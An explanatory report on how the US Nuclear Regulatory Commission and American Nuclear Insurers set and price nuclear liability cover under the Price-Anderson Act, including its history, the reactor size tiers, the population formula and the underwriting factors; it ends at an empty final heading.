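# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets financial protection requirements under the Price-Anderson Act

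## What the Price-Anderson Act requires and who carries it out

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that sets who pays, and how much, when an accident at a civilian nuclear facility harms people or property beyond the site. Congress passed it in September 1957 as an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and has renewed it several times, most recently until the end of 2065. A company or institution that holds a licence to run a reactor (a licensee) must show in advance that it can pay claims from an accident. If an accident at a large power reactor uses up that reactor's insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors pay as well, up to a legal ceiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear facilities, has administered the scheme since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

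### The bargain of 1957

Nuclear technology began in the United States as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and a consortium soon built an experimental plant. Chief Justice Warren Burger later wrote that the companies then found the profits uncertain and the risks substantial.

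A study that the AEC released in 1957 estimated that a reactor accident could, in the worst case, cause 3,400 immediate deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The reactor in the study was a sixth to an eighth the size of those in ordinary use twenty years later. These figures come from *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), an Environmental Law Reporter article on the court case described below. According to the article, insurers could not assess such a risk and would offer no more than $60 million of cover per plant. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability.

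Congress granted the limit and added public money. The federal government promised to indemnify licensees, or pay claims on their behalf, for up to $500 million beyond the private insurance. The law capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. That conversion is from a draft report to Congress that the consultancy ICF wrote for the NRC and that the agency's chairman, Christopher Hanson (2021), approved in a *Response Sheet*. Congress wanted to ensure that money would be available to compensate victims and to remove the threat of liability that kept private firms away.

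The total was 8 per cent of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. It combined the amount insurers could pool with the amount the government would add, and Congress has never since based the ceiling on an estimate of harm.

### Public liability, the limit and the operator

The cover must pay for what the Act calls "public liability." Congress defined this in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare* as any legal liability that results from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation, including a state's reasonable extra costs of responding. In a nuclear incident, the radioactive, toxic, explosive or otherwise hazardous properties of nuclear material injure people, damage property or prevent its use. A precautionary evacuation is one that an authorised state or local official reasonably orders when danger is imminent but no nuclear incident has occurred.

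Congress excluded acts of war, workers' compensation claims by employees at the site, and damage to the plant itself from Price-Anderson coverage. After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, while insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs. Only the insurers' payments fell under Price-Anderson. The NRC has since required separate property insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant.

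"Financial protection" means the ability to pay public liability claims and the costs of investigating and defending against them. The NRC makes it a condition of the licence.

The limit of liability is the legal ceiling on total public liability for one nuclear incident. For reactors with a capacity of 100 megawatts of electricity (MWe) or more, which include all current US commercial reactors, the U.S. Code sets the ceiling equal to the financial protection that the licensee must have, plus a small surcharge. The ceiling and the money available to victims therefore rise together when insurers offer more cover or utilities open more reactors, and fall when reactors close and leave the scheme. For most smaller facilities, the ceiling is about $560 million, as it was in 1957.

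Damage from an accident could exceed the current limit of roughly $16 billion. ICF's analysts collected licensees' own calculations of off-site economic costs for the most extreme accident at their plants, which range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. Congress has promised to review any accident that exceeds the limit and to take whatever action it finds necessary for full and prompt compensation, but it has not said where the money would come from.

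The Act also uses channelling, which directs the duty to pay towards the operator of the facility. Congress did this by defining the persons covered as the licensee and "any other person who may be liable", whatever that person's connection with the plant. At Three Mile Island, the same financial protection covered the owners, the operator, the engineering and maintenance firms, and the equipment vendors. A claimant can reach the money without working out which of them was at fault or suing them all. Channelling also removes the danger that one faulty component could bankrupt a supplier. Suppliers would not have taken part without this protection.

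### How today's layers came about

In 1957 Congress hoped the industry would need the liability limit for only ten years, but in 1965 it extended the scheme. The extension reduced the federal indemnity by one dollar for each dollar of private coverage above $60 million, which kept the total at $560 million.

The 1966 amendments addressed victims' ability to recover damages, which seemed to vary by state and to be doubtful in some. They introduced the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a substantial release beyond the site that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. Once the NRC declares one, defendants lose most of the usual defences, and claimants need prove only their injury or damage, its amount, and that the release caused it. The NRC has more discretion here than under most other parts of the scheme, because it alone decides whether an event qualifies and no court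 may review the decision.

In 1975 Congress began to withdraw the government's money. President Ford had vetoed an earlier bill in 1974 because it let Congress, without his signature, stop the law from taking effect. The White House file *12/31/75 HR8631 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1975) contains his officials' account of the second bill. It gave large reactors a new layer of cover for which licensees would pay almost nothing in advance. If an accident cost more than private insurance covered, the licensee of each large reactor would owe a share of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. This payment, owed only after a loss, is called a retrospective or deferred premium.

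Each new reactor now reduced the government's exposure by $5 million. When the Supreme Court reviewed the scheme in 1978, the 63 reactors then operating would have contributed $315 million after a major accident and private insurers $140 million, leaving the Treasury to cover $105 million. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. The reactors' combined contribution reached $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance equalled the $560 million liability limit. This ended the federal indemnity for large operating reactors, and from then on each new licence raised the limit itself. The indemnity survives for smaller reactors, for federal agencies that run reactors, and for universities and other non-profit educational licensees.

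In 1988, Congress raised the most that each reactor could owe from $5 million to $63 million and required adjustments for inflation. It also gave the federal courts jurisdiction over all claims. The same amendments ended the NRC's power, held since 1975, to set lower deferred premiums for particular reactors based on their size, location and other hazards.

In 2005 Congress raised the cap again, to $95.8 million, and extended the Act to 2025. It also allowed a cluster of small modular reactors at one site, each of 100 to 300 MWe, to count as a single reactor. Before the next expiry the NRC had to report on whether the country still needed the scheme. The draft that Hanson marked up contained a proposal to extend the Act by ten years, so that Congress could review it once advanced reactors had developed further. Hanson (2021) sent ICF's finished report, *The Price-Anderson Act* by Arceneaux,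 Archibald and colleagues (2021), to Congress that December and recommended continuing the Act with only modest changes. In March 2024 Congress extended it to 31 December 2065. Reactors already in the scheme keep their coverage for as long as they operate, so the expiry date applies only to those that have yet to obtain a licence or construction permit.

The resulting layers for a large reactor appear below. The amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

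| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer | Private insurers, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Secondary layer | Licensees of all 95 reactors in the plan, after the accident | About $15 billion (about $158 million per reactor) |
| Surcharge on the secondary layer | The same licensees, if claims and legal costs exceed both layers | About $0.75 billion (up to 5 per cent more per reactor) |
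| Federal indemnity | US government | Nothing for this class |
| Beyond the limit of liability | Whomever Congress chooses | No fixed sum |

The total is about $16.3 billion, and licensees would owe about 97 per cent of it only after an accident. No accident has yet reached the secondary layer. Three Mile Island, which produced more claims than any other accident, used about half of the $140 million then in the first layer.

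### Why the Supreme Court upheld the limit

In 1973, an environmental group, a trade union and forty people who lived near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to challenge the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability, which caps what victims can recover. The district court agreed and declared the Act unconstitutional. It found that the limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, gave victims nothing in exchange for their right to sue, and burdened people living near reactors for the benefit of everyone else.

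The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* Burger, writing for the majority, treated the limit as an ordinary economic regulation, which the challengers could defeat only by showing that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He found the limit rational because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors and they would not do so without it. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, since it had to rest on "imponderables", but accepted $560 million because an accident causing more damage than that seemed extremely unlikely and Congress had committed to act if one happened. In return for the limit, victims got an assured fund and did not have to prove fault, whereas otherwise they might have sued a utility that had already run out of money.

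In its ruling, the majority applied a lenient test and never found that $560 million would be enough. The Environmental Law Reporter pointed out that if claims ran to many billions, victims might recover ten cents on the dollar or less, and that nobody could tell how firm Congress's commitment was. Three of the nine justices would not have decided the constitutional question.

Burger gave two reasons why a limit on liability would not make utilities reckless. The government reviewed each licence application as strictly as before, and a utility that had an accident would itself suffer perhaps the largest damages. Neither reason depends on what liability cover costs, so the Court left open whether the price of insurance affects safety.

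### Who decides what

Congress has kept the largest decisions for itself. It requires large reactors to carry the most private insurance available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, and it set the cap on retrospective premiums and the formula for the liability limit.

The NRC turns these rules into licence conditions and adjusts the cap for inflation at least once every five years. It has more discretion over smaller facilities, for which it may require less than the maximum after considering the price of insurance and the facility's type, size, location and purpose. It can also extend the requirements to some licensees Congress did not name, as it did in 1977 for plants that process plutonium. It decided there was no apparent need to do so for other holders of nuclear material after a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and one of its own. If liability from an accident might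 exceed the limit, the NRC must propose to a court how to divide the money.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, writes all US nuclear liability policies. Pooling lets the companies share a risk that none would want to take alone. The law requires large reactors to carry the maximum insurance available, so the amount ANI's members are willing to commit becomes, in practice, the legal requirement. The insurers also handle claims. During the Three Mile Island evacuation, their adjusters advanced living expenses to families and asked them to return what they did not use. Families returned several thousand dollars.

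Licensees initially pay for all of this. The law would let them use self-insurance or other proof of funds for the primary layer, but they have always bought policies. The federal district court for the area where the accident happened hears the claims and applies that state's law unless it conflicts with the Act. If claims may exceed the liability limit, total payments cannot exceed 15 per cent of that limit without the court's approval.

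The amount of cover that the licensee of a large reactor must have depends on the insurers' capacity, the number of reactors and a cap in the statute, so the NRC has little to decide. ANI and Congress largely determine what the cover costs and whether licensees pay more for more dangerous plants. ANI sets the yearly premium, and Congress sets the cap on the deferred premium. The NRC collects only a fee for the indemnity, at a rate that Congress fixed for commercial reactors.

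An exposure-based charge varies with how much harm a facility could do, based on factors such as its size and the number of people nearby. A risk-based charge also varies with how likely that harm is, given how safely the operator runs the plant. The deferred premium is neither, because after an accident operators owe the same share for every large reactor, regardless of its location or safety record.

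Critics call the Act's liability limit an unjustified subsidy because operators buy no coverage for the worst accidents and so never pay the full cost of those accidents. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might produce less money for victims, and produce it later. That reply addresses what victims receive, but not whether operators pay too little.

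## How NRC rules set the amount of cover

Section 170(b) of the Atomic Energy Act contains one rule for large power reactors and another for other licensees. The licensee of a reactor that makes electricity and has a capacity of 100 MWe or more must carry "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources". The default for other licensees is similar, the full amount of liability insurance that private insurers offer, but the NRC may let them carry less. If it does, it must put its criteria in writing and consider such factors as "the cost and terms of private insurance", the "type, size, and location of the licensed activity and other factors pertaining to the ...", and "the nature and purpose of the licensed activity".

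That gives the NRC considerable discretion. "Other factors pertaining to the hazard" could include a reactor's design, its operator's record or the calculated odds of an accident, and the words "such factors as" leave the list open. The NRC's criteria are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), part of the agency's financial protection rules, 10 CFR Part 140. For reactors, the amount of cover required under these criteria depends almost entirely on how much power the reactor produces and how many people live near it.

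### Five tiers of reactor

Section 140.11 of the rules sets fixed amounts for the smallest and largest reactors, and section 140.12 gives a formula for those in between. The lower size boundaries are in megawatts of heat (MWt), and the top one is in megawatts of electricity.

| Reactor | Cover the licensee must hold | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kilowatts of heat | $1 million | Fixed sum |
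| Above 10 kilowatts, up to 1 MWt | $1.5 million | Fixed sum |
| Above 1 MWt, up to 10 MWt | $2.5 million | Fixed sum |
| Above 10 MWt, below 100 MWe | $4.5 million to $74 million | Formula using power and nearby population |
| 100 MWe or more | $500 million, plus the secondary layer | Insurers' maximum, plus deferred premiums up to a cap that Congress set |

Federal agencies and non-profit educational institutions have separate rules, so the three lowest tiers apply only to small reactors held by other licensees. Testing reactors above 1 MWt use the formula instead of the $2.5 million tier, and the formula has a floor of $4.5 million. A 5 MWt testing reactor therefore needs almost twice the cover of an ordinary 5 MWt reactor. This is one of the few cases in which a reactor's purpose changes the amount.

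A licensee with several reactors at one location needs only the highest primary amount that any one of them would require, provided the policy covers them all. A station with three large reactors buys $500 million of primary cover, the same as a station with one, although it would owe deferred premiums for all three.

### How the primary amount rises

In a letter on 14 July 2023, ANI told the NRC that it would raise the maximum cover it offers from $450 million to $500 million on 1 January 2024. The NRC adopted the new maximum as the top-tier amount by changing one number in section 140.11. Its acting executive director signed the final rule on 29 September, to take effect on the same date as ANI's increase.

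The NRC issued *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) without asking for public comment. US agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but they may skip this step if they find good cause to think it unnecessary. The NRC found that the Price-Anderson Act required a "non-discretionary adjustment" and that comments could not have changed the figure. For the same reason, it prepared no cost-benefit analysis, noting that the rule "does not involve an exercise of Commission discretion."

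The NRC handled the previous increase the same way. ANI gave notice on 15 June 2016 that its maximum would rise from $375 million to $450 million on 1 January 2017, and the NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2016) adopted that figure and date, again without public comment. In 2016 the commissioners who head the agency had told their staff to submit a plan for every rulemaking not already delegated. The executive director, McCree (2016), therefore asked in *Revised Delegation of Authority to the Executive Director for Operations* for permission to issue the insurance rule himself, along with an update to the agency's freedom-of-information procedures. He argued that both rules followed from statutes, raised no policy decisions and needed no public comment. An acting executive director signed the insurance rule a month later.

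Congress asked for the maximum cover available "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so someone has to decide whether the cost and terms are reasonable. The NRC's account of its own role is mostly right, but it leaves out this decision. In both notices the NRC quoted the phrase, reported ANI's new maximum and adopted it, without any finding about what the extra cover would cost. A utility that thought the last $50 million overpriced could have had grounds to object under the statute, but the NRC held no comment period.

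The NRC's practice can be defended on practical grounds. There is only one insurance pool in the market, so the agency has no competing quote to compare with ANI's offer. If it found the price unreasonable, it could only require less insurance, because section 170(b) gives it no power over the premium. ANI's member companies decide its maximum according to how much of the risk they are willing to take.

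Leaving the amount to the insurers has produced a primary layer that looks much larger than it used to and, after inflation, is not. The draft report to Congress that Hanson approved contains a history of the required amounts:

| Year of the NRC or AEC rule | Required primary cover | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $60 million | $518 million |
| 1966 | $74 million | $584 million |
| 1975 | $125 million | $594 million |
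| 1979 | $160 million | $563 million |
| 1989 | $200 million | $412 million |
| 2003 | $300 million | $417 million |
| 2010 | $375 million | $440 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $469 million |

The requirement stayed at $160 million for ten years after Three Mile Island and then at $200 million for fourteen. Congress required the NRC to adjust the cap on deferred premiums for inflation but not the primary layer, which changes only when ANI changes the amount of coverage it offers.

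ICF's analysts saw no need for Congress to intervene. They noted that ANI's members had been raising the amount of primary cover regularly, whatever the state of the wider insurance market, and that these increases add little to the total because most of it comes from the secondary layer. The $50 million increase in 2024 was about 0.3 per cent of the total. The primary layer matters more for an accident the size of Three Mile Island, which it could pay for several times over without payments from other utilities.

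### The population formula

For reactors above 10 MWt and below 100 MWe, the NRC does exercise the discretion that Congress gave it, through a formula in section 140.12:

x = B × P

Here x is the amount of cover in dollars, B is a base amount and P is a population factor. The base amount is $185 for each kilowatt of heat the licence allows the reactor to produce. The population factor runs from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2.

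To find P, the licensee first draws a circle around the reactor. Its radius in miles is the square root of the reactor's power in MWt, so a reactor with four times the power has a circle twice as wide. The licensee then lists every "minor civil division", a census unit such as a township, that lies wholly or partly inside the circle. It divides the population of each one by the square of the distance, to the nearest mile, between the reactor and the division's geographic centre. Any distance under one mile counts as one. Finally it adds up the results and reads P from a scale:

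| Sum of population ÷ distance² | P |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or less | 1.0 |
| Above 1,000, up to 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Above 3,000, up to 5,000 | 1.4 |
| Above 5,000, up to 7,000 | 1.6 |
| Above 7,000, up to 9,000 | 1.8 |
| Above 9,000 | 2.0 |

Take a hypothetical reactor of 250 MWt, which would deliver roughly 80 MWe. The base amount is $185 × 250,000 kilowatts, or $46.25 million. The radius is the square root of 250, or 15.8 miles. Suppose the circle takes in three towns, with 20,000 people at 5 miles, 60,000 at 10 miles and 30,000 at 15 miles:

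- 20,000 ÷ 5² = 800
- 60,000 ÷ 10² = 600
- 30,000 ÷ 15² = 133

The sum is 1,533, so P is 1.2 and the licensee must carry $46.25 million × 1.2 = $55.5 million. If the result were not a multiple of $100,000, the licensee would round it up to the next one.

Distance strongly affects this calculation. The nearest town has the fewest people of the three but contributes more than half of the sum. If that town were 2 miles away instead of 5, it would contribute 5,000, P would rise to 1.6 and the requirement would reach the $74 million ceiling. Doubling the population of all three towns would raise the sum to 3,067 and the requirement by 17 per cent, to $64.8 million.

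P also stops rising early. A city of a million people 5 miles away would give a sum of 40,000, more than four times the level at which P reaches its maximum. The 250 MWt reactor would need $46.3 million of cover in empty country and $74 million near that city, about 60 per cent more.

The formula bases cover on exposure. Power roughly indicates how much radioactive material a reactor holds, and the population sum roughly indicates how many people a release could reach. The formula leaves out the likelihood of an accident, so two reactors of the same power at the same site need the same cover even if one is far less likely to have an accident. The NRC could have accounted for that likelihood under the statute's "other factors pertaining to the hazard."

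### Figures from the 1950s and 1960s

The formula dates from 1960. Under Section 140.12, the licensee takes populations from the 1950 census "or later data available from the Bureau". This wording allows newer figures but does not require them, so the sum could leave out a suburb that grew up after 1950.

The $74 million ceiling also dates from the 1960s. It was the most coverage that insurers would sell in 1966, and the AEC amended the section in June 1967. Since then, the NRC has raised the requirement for large reactors as insurers have offered more coverage. It has left the ceiling for smaller reactors unchanged, even when it amended the section in March 2026 to cover reactors licensed under its new Part 53.

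The $185 rate may also be based on the amount of insurance available on the market. At that rate, a reactor with a population factor of 1 reaches $74 million at exactly 400 MWt, which suggests that officials divided the available insurance by a round reactor size. The rule doesn't explain how the rate was derived or tie it to an estimate of what an accident would cost.

The NRC has left these figures unchanged while the insurers' maximum has grown. The example reactor's $55.5 million would have been three quarters of all the liability insurance available for one site in 1967, but is about a ninth today. If the NRC had raised the rate and the ceiling in step with that maximum, the same reactor would need $375 million.

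This has mattered little so far, because every commercial power reactor now operating in the United States is above 100 MWe. It would matter if companies build the small reactors they are now designing. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would change Part 140. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal was meant for reactors of 100 MWe or smaller, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*.

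### The step at 100 megawatts

A 99 MWe reactor produces about 297 MWt of heat, so under the formula its licensee needs between $55 million and $74 million of cover, depending on the site. At 100 MWe, the primary requirement rises to $500 million, seven to nine times as much, and the licensee must also join the secondary layer.

The limit of liability also rises about 29-fold, from about $560 million below the threshold to about $16.3 billion above it, even though the two reactors could do nearly the same damage.

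Congress set this threshold, but the NRC decides how much cover reactors below it must carry. The statute requires a small reactor to carry all the private insurance available unless the NRC allows less, which it has. According to the draft that Hanson approved, the NRC has never required so much from a smaller licensee that the liability limit rose above $560 million. If it did require the full amount, smaller licensees might also have to join the secondary layer, because section 170(b) requires that of licensees who must carry the maximum primary insurance.

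The 100 MWe threshold applies to the electrical capacity of each reactor, so a group of small reactors can require much less cover than one large reactor with the same total capacity. If a company builds ten 90 MWe reactors at a single site, the formula applies to each, and the licensee needs only the highest amount that any one of them would require, which is no more than $74 million. The licensee of a single 900 MWe reactor would need $500 million and have to take part in the secondary layer. The special treatment that Congress gave to clusters in 2005 does not change this, since it applies only to units of 100 to 300 MWe.

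The top tier covers only reactors designed to produce electrical energy. As section 140.12 stands, a reactor that makes only heat for industry would therefore come under the formula and its $74 million ceiling, whatever its size. ICF considered whether the Act's reliance on electrical capacity would stop the NRC from imposing suitable requirements on such reactors. According to the draft, the NRC thought the Act needed no change on this point, which leaves any remedy to the agency's own rules.

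### Plutonium plants and other fixed sums

A few facilities other than operating reactors have their own requirements. The most demanding applies to the plutonium plants that the NRC chose to bring into the scheme in 1977. Under the definitions in the NRC's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, this requirement covers a plant making plutonium fuel if its licence allows it to hold at least 5 kilograms of plutonium or process at least 1 kilogram, not counting material already sealed in fuel rods or other sealed sources.

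Each such plant must carry $200 million, regardless of its location or how much plutonium it handles above the threshold. The requirement was originally $125 million, which was then the most that insurers offered for a reactor. The NRC amended the plutonium rule in the same Federal Register notices of 1977, 1979 and 1989 that raised the reactor figure, and $200 million was the insurers' maximum in 1989. The plutonium figure did not change when the maximum rose to $300 million in 2003, and it is now 40 per cent of what a large reactor must carry. The NRC may set a lower amount for these plants, but the present amount seems to result more from the NRC no longer raising the two figures together than from a new assessment of the hazard.

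A company that is building a reactor and is licensed to store fresh fuel at the site must carry only $1 million of cover until the reactor is allowed to operate.

Part 140 sets no fixed amount of cover for uranium enrichment plants. They must hold liability insurance of the type and in the amounts that the NRC "considers appropriate". This gives the NRC more discretion over amounts than any other provision of Part 140, but for enrichment plants built after 1990, that discretion comes from a section of the Atomic Energy Act outside the Price-Anderson system.

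### Proving that the cover exists

Sections 140.14 to 140.19 deal with evidence of financial protection. A licensee may rely on an insurance policy, its own resources, another arrangement that the NRC approves, or a combination of these. It may not switch from one to another without the NRC's written approval.

Insurance is an easy way for a licensee to provide financial protection. The licensee files a copy of the policy with a certificate from the insurer that the copy is true and the policy is in force. If the insurer has already filed its standard policy form with the NRC, the licensee need only file the page listing the details of the cover. The NRC may also require proof that the insurer is legally authorised to do business in the United States and has a "clear ability" to meet its obligations. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the licensee must report its renewal or file proof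 of other protection.

A licensee that wanted to rely on its own money would face a harder test, because it would have to show that it "clearly has adequate resources", starting with three years of annual financial statements and an accountant's opinion on them. If the latest statements were more than 90 days old, the NRC would expect newer ones, and it could ask for further information at any time. The rules set no ratio of assets to liabilities and no minimum credit rating, so the NRC would have to use its own judgment of the company's finances.

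Once the NRC is satisfied with the financial protection, it writes its approval into the licence. The licensee must promptly report any material change, and the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence if it finds the protection inadequate.

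## How American Nuclear Insurers prices the primary layer

ANI sets the premium for the primary layer, and the NRC has no say in it. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the NRC's backgrounder. ANI's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, have almost no record of serious accidents to guide them.

Most of what the public knows about ANI's pricing methods comes from ANI itself, which contributed much of the insurance chapter in the NRC's draft report to Congress. Arceneaux and colleagues completed the final version in December 2021. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), and McClure, in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968), were more candid about the origin of the first prices.

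### Who carries the risk

In the mid-1950s a $5 million liability policy was large, and Butler guessed that the world's insurers together would put up no more than $20 million for a single risk. Reactor owners were asking for $50 million to $100 million. The AEC appointed leading insurance executives to study the problem, and they concluded that companies would have to pool their money. In 1956 shareholder-owned insurers formed one liability pool and policyholder-owned insurers formed another, together offering $60 million per site. ANI grew out of the shareholder-owned insurers' pool.

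In September 1957 the AEC decided that a 400 MWt reactor needed the full $60 million of cover, and it divided that sum by the reactor's power to get a rate of $150 per kilowatt. The later rate of $185 was probably calculated the same way.

ANI is an unincorporated association that issues policies, collects premiums and handles claims for its member insurance companies, which supply the money. Each member agrees to pay a fixed share of insured losses, up to a maximum per policy, and receives the same share of the premiums after expenses. The members are liable severally, not jointly, so none has to cover another's default. If a company with a 5 per cent share of a $500 million policy became insolvent, up to $25 million could go unpaid. ANI reduces this risk by admitting only companies that meet its standards of financial strength.

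ANI had 23 members in 2019. They kept about two thirds of the risk on each policy and passed the rest to reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

| Who carried the risk in 2019 | Share | Part of a $450 million policy |
|---|---|---|
| ANI's 23 members | 66 per cent | $297 million |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | 27.1 per cent | $122 million |
| Other reinsurers around the world | 6.9 per cent | $31 million |

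Each member's share averages about $13 million. Together the members had more than $300 billion of surplus, the money an insurer holds beyond what it expects to owe, so a total loss at one site would have cost them about 0.1 percent of it. By that measure they could have offered far more, and ANI does not always know why they don't.

The two original pools had 246 members in 1959. By 1998 ANI had 58, of which 47 took part in the liability programme, and they kept only 31.1 per cent of the risk. Mergers have since reduced the number. Several members left after the attacks of September 2001 because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and one left after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The remaining insurers are larger and keep more of the risk. When ANI raised its maximum by $75 million in 2017, they covered the whole increase themselves.

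NEIL is the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, so its members are also its customers. After a loss, it can charge them up to ten times their annual premium, according to a notice on Business Wire. The utilities as a group therefore back more than a quarter of the private insurance in the primary layer. ANI's members in turn reinsure part of NEIL's coverage for plant damage, according to the policy descriptions in American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

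Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. According to McClure, insurers insisted on this because each company had pledged to the pools the most it was willing to lose, and it could not accept further claims for the same accident through its customers' home or business policies. The exclusions made large pools possible but left reactor owners with nowhere else to buy nuclear coverage.

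### One limit for the life of the plant

A reactor owner buys ANI's Facility Form policy, which covers the operator and anyone else who may be liable for an accident, except the federal government. The policy stays in force until someone cancels it or claims use it up. It pays for injury or damage caused while it was in force, if claimants come forward within ten years of cancellation.

The $500 million limit covers the whole life of the policy, and both payments to claimants and spending on lawyers reduce it. ANI can restore the limit at its discretion and generally has. The insurers chose a single limit because radiation can harm someone gradually over several years, and with a new policy each year, one such injury might have drawn on several full limits. An operator's yearly premium keeps the existing limit available and does not buy another $500 million.

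The federal government reinsures ANI's terrorism losses, above a deductible, under a separate law. Without that reinsurance, ANI would probably replace each site's terrorism limit with one limit for the whole industry. The Facility Form premium therefore does not include the full cost of the coverage.

A separate policy covers contract workers' claims, with one limit that all the insured plants share. ANI found no clear way to distinguish plants by their risk of such claims, so in 2019 it charged a flat $67,000 per reactor.

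### How the underwriters rate a reactor

The first underwriters set a price for a hypothetical typical power reactor and priced each real reactor by comparison with it. They assigned each reactor values for its type, use, size, location and containment, and compared them with the hypothetical reactor's values. ANI has since added operating history to these factors.

| Factor | What the underwriters consider | Why it affects the price |
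|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the reactor is cooled by boiling water, pressurised water or gas | Insurers believe that some designs are more hazardous |
| Use | Power, testing, research or training | Frequent starts and stops probably add hazard, and research reactors have more people around them |
| Size | Heat output in MWt | A larger reactor could do more damage |
| Location | Population and property values within a set radius | More people and property could suffer harm |
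| Containment | Whether a structure fully encloses the reactor | Containment can keep a release from leaving the plant |
| Operating history | Releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events | A poor record may point to future claims |

A reactor's size and location usually affect its premium most. Both are measures of exposure, like the NRC's formula for smaller reactors, although ANI also counts property values. The price is partly risk-based because underwriters compare each reactor's operating history with those of all the reactors they insure, then add a charge or give a credit. The comparison includes "regulatory performance," so the NRC's findings about a plant can affect its premium.

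Neither Butler nor the NRC draft gives the weight of each factor. Butler explained that the formula was too crude to produce actual prices in every case, so the pools had not published it in full. The pools did file their rating procedures with the states, which regulate insurance.

Reactors at the same site share one policy limit, and ANI discounts the premium for each reactor after the first. In 2019 the average premium for $450 million of coverage was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million at a site with two and $1.9 million at a site with three. The second reactor added about half as much to the premium as the first, and the third added about two fifths as much as the first.

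In the early years the underwriters applied the five factors only to the first $1 million of cover and priced each further million on a fixed scale. McClure set out the scale that the pools used in 1968, and the right-hand columns below apply it to his example of a reactor whose first million of cover cost $50,000 a year.

| Layer of cover | Price of each million, relative to the first | Price of each million | Price of the layer |
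|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 100 per cent | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Next $4 million | 50 per cent | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $5 million | 20 per cent | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Next $10 million | 10 per cent | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Next $20 million | 5 per cent | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Next $20 million | 2.5 per cent | $1,250 | $25,000 |
| Last $14 million | 2 per cent | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| All $74 million | | | $339,000 |

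The first $10 million of coverage cost $200,000, well over half the total premium, while the last $34 million cost $39,000. The underwriters assumed that small losses were much more likely than very large ones. They also charged at least $1,000 per million dollars of coverage for any power reactor, however safe it seemed. The last layer in this example costs exactly that minimum, so its price would have been the same if a total loss had been much less likely.

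### Inspections and the engineering rating factor

ANI's engineers inspect the plants it insures. They gather information for rating, recommend ways to reduce losses and help investigate claims, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Seth Breitmaier, who directs specialty risk engineering at ANI, said on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, that the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend itself against any that arise.

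For the Facility Form policy, the engineers look at how a plant monitors its discharges and groundwater, manages and ships radioactive waste, prevents fires and prepares for emergencies. For the workers' policy, they look at radiation protection, including training and dose measurement. Fire protection and emergency planning matter in a major accident. Most of the other subjects concern small amounts of radiation that leave a plant or reach its workers in normal operation, which have led to most past claims.

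The results can change a site's engineering rating factor, which can change the premium. Breitmaier said, for example, that a plant that does not deal properly with natural hazards could pay more for insurance or become uninsurable. The factor probably overlaps with the credits and charges for operating history, but ANI has not said how much the factor can change a premium. The NRC draft treats earthquakes and weather as part of a site's location, whereas Breitmaier said that the engineers assess natural hazards separately from the underwriters' rating.

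ANI does its own inspections but also uses the work of others. When a new operator prepares to run a plant, ANI's staff first follow the NRC's evaluation and then look at reviews by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

Companies planning new reactors go through a longer review by ANI's engineers, underwriters and claims specialists. Breitmaier said the length of the review depends on the site's history, how familiar the technology is, and whether ANI's small staff are free. He does not regard unfamiliar designs as necessarily riskier. A data centre beside the reactor typically doesn't affect the engineers' review, but it can affect the premium because an accident could damage very valuable property.

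ANI declines some risks at any price. Palaia (2021), ANI's vice president for underwriting, wrote that it routinely refuses to cover Energy Department contractors. Many of the department's sites have decades of contamination, and insurers would struggle to distinguish harm caused by old operations from harm that began under the new policy. ANI applies the same reasoning to commercial projects on used industrial land, where checking the site can take months.

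### Judgment in place of statistics

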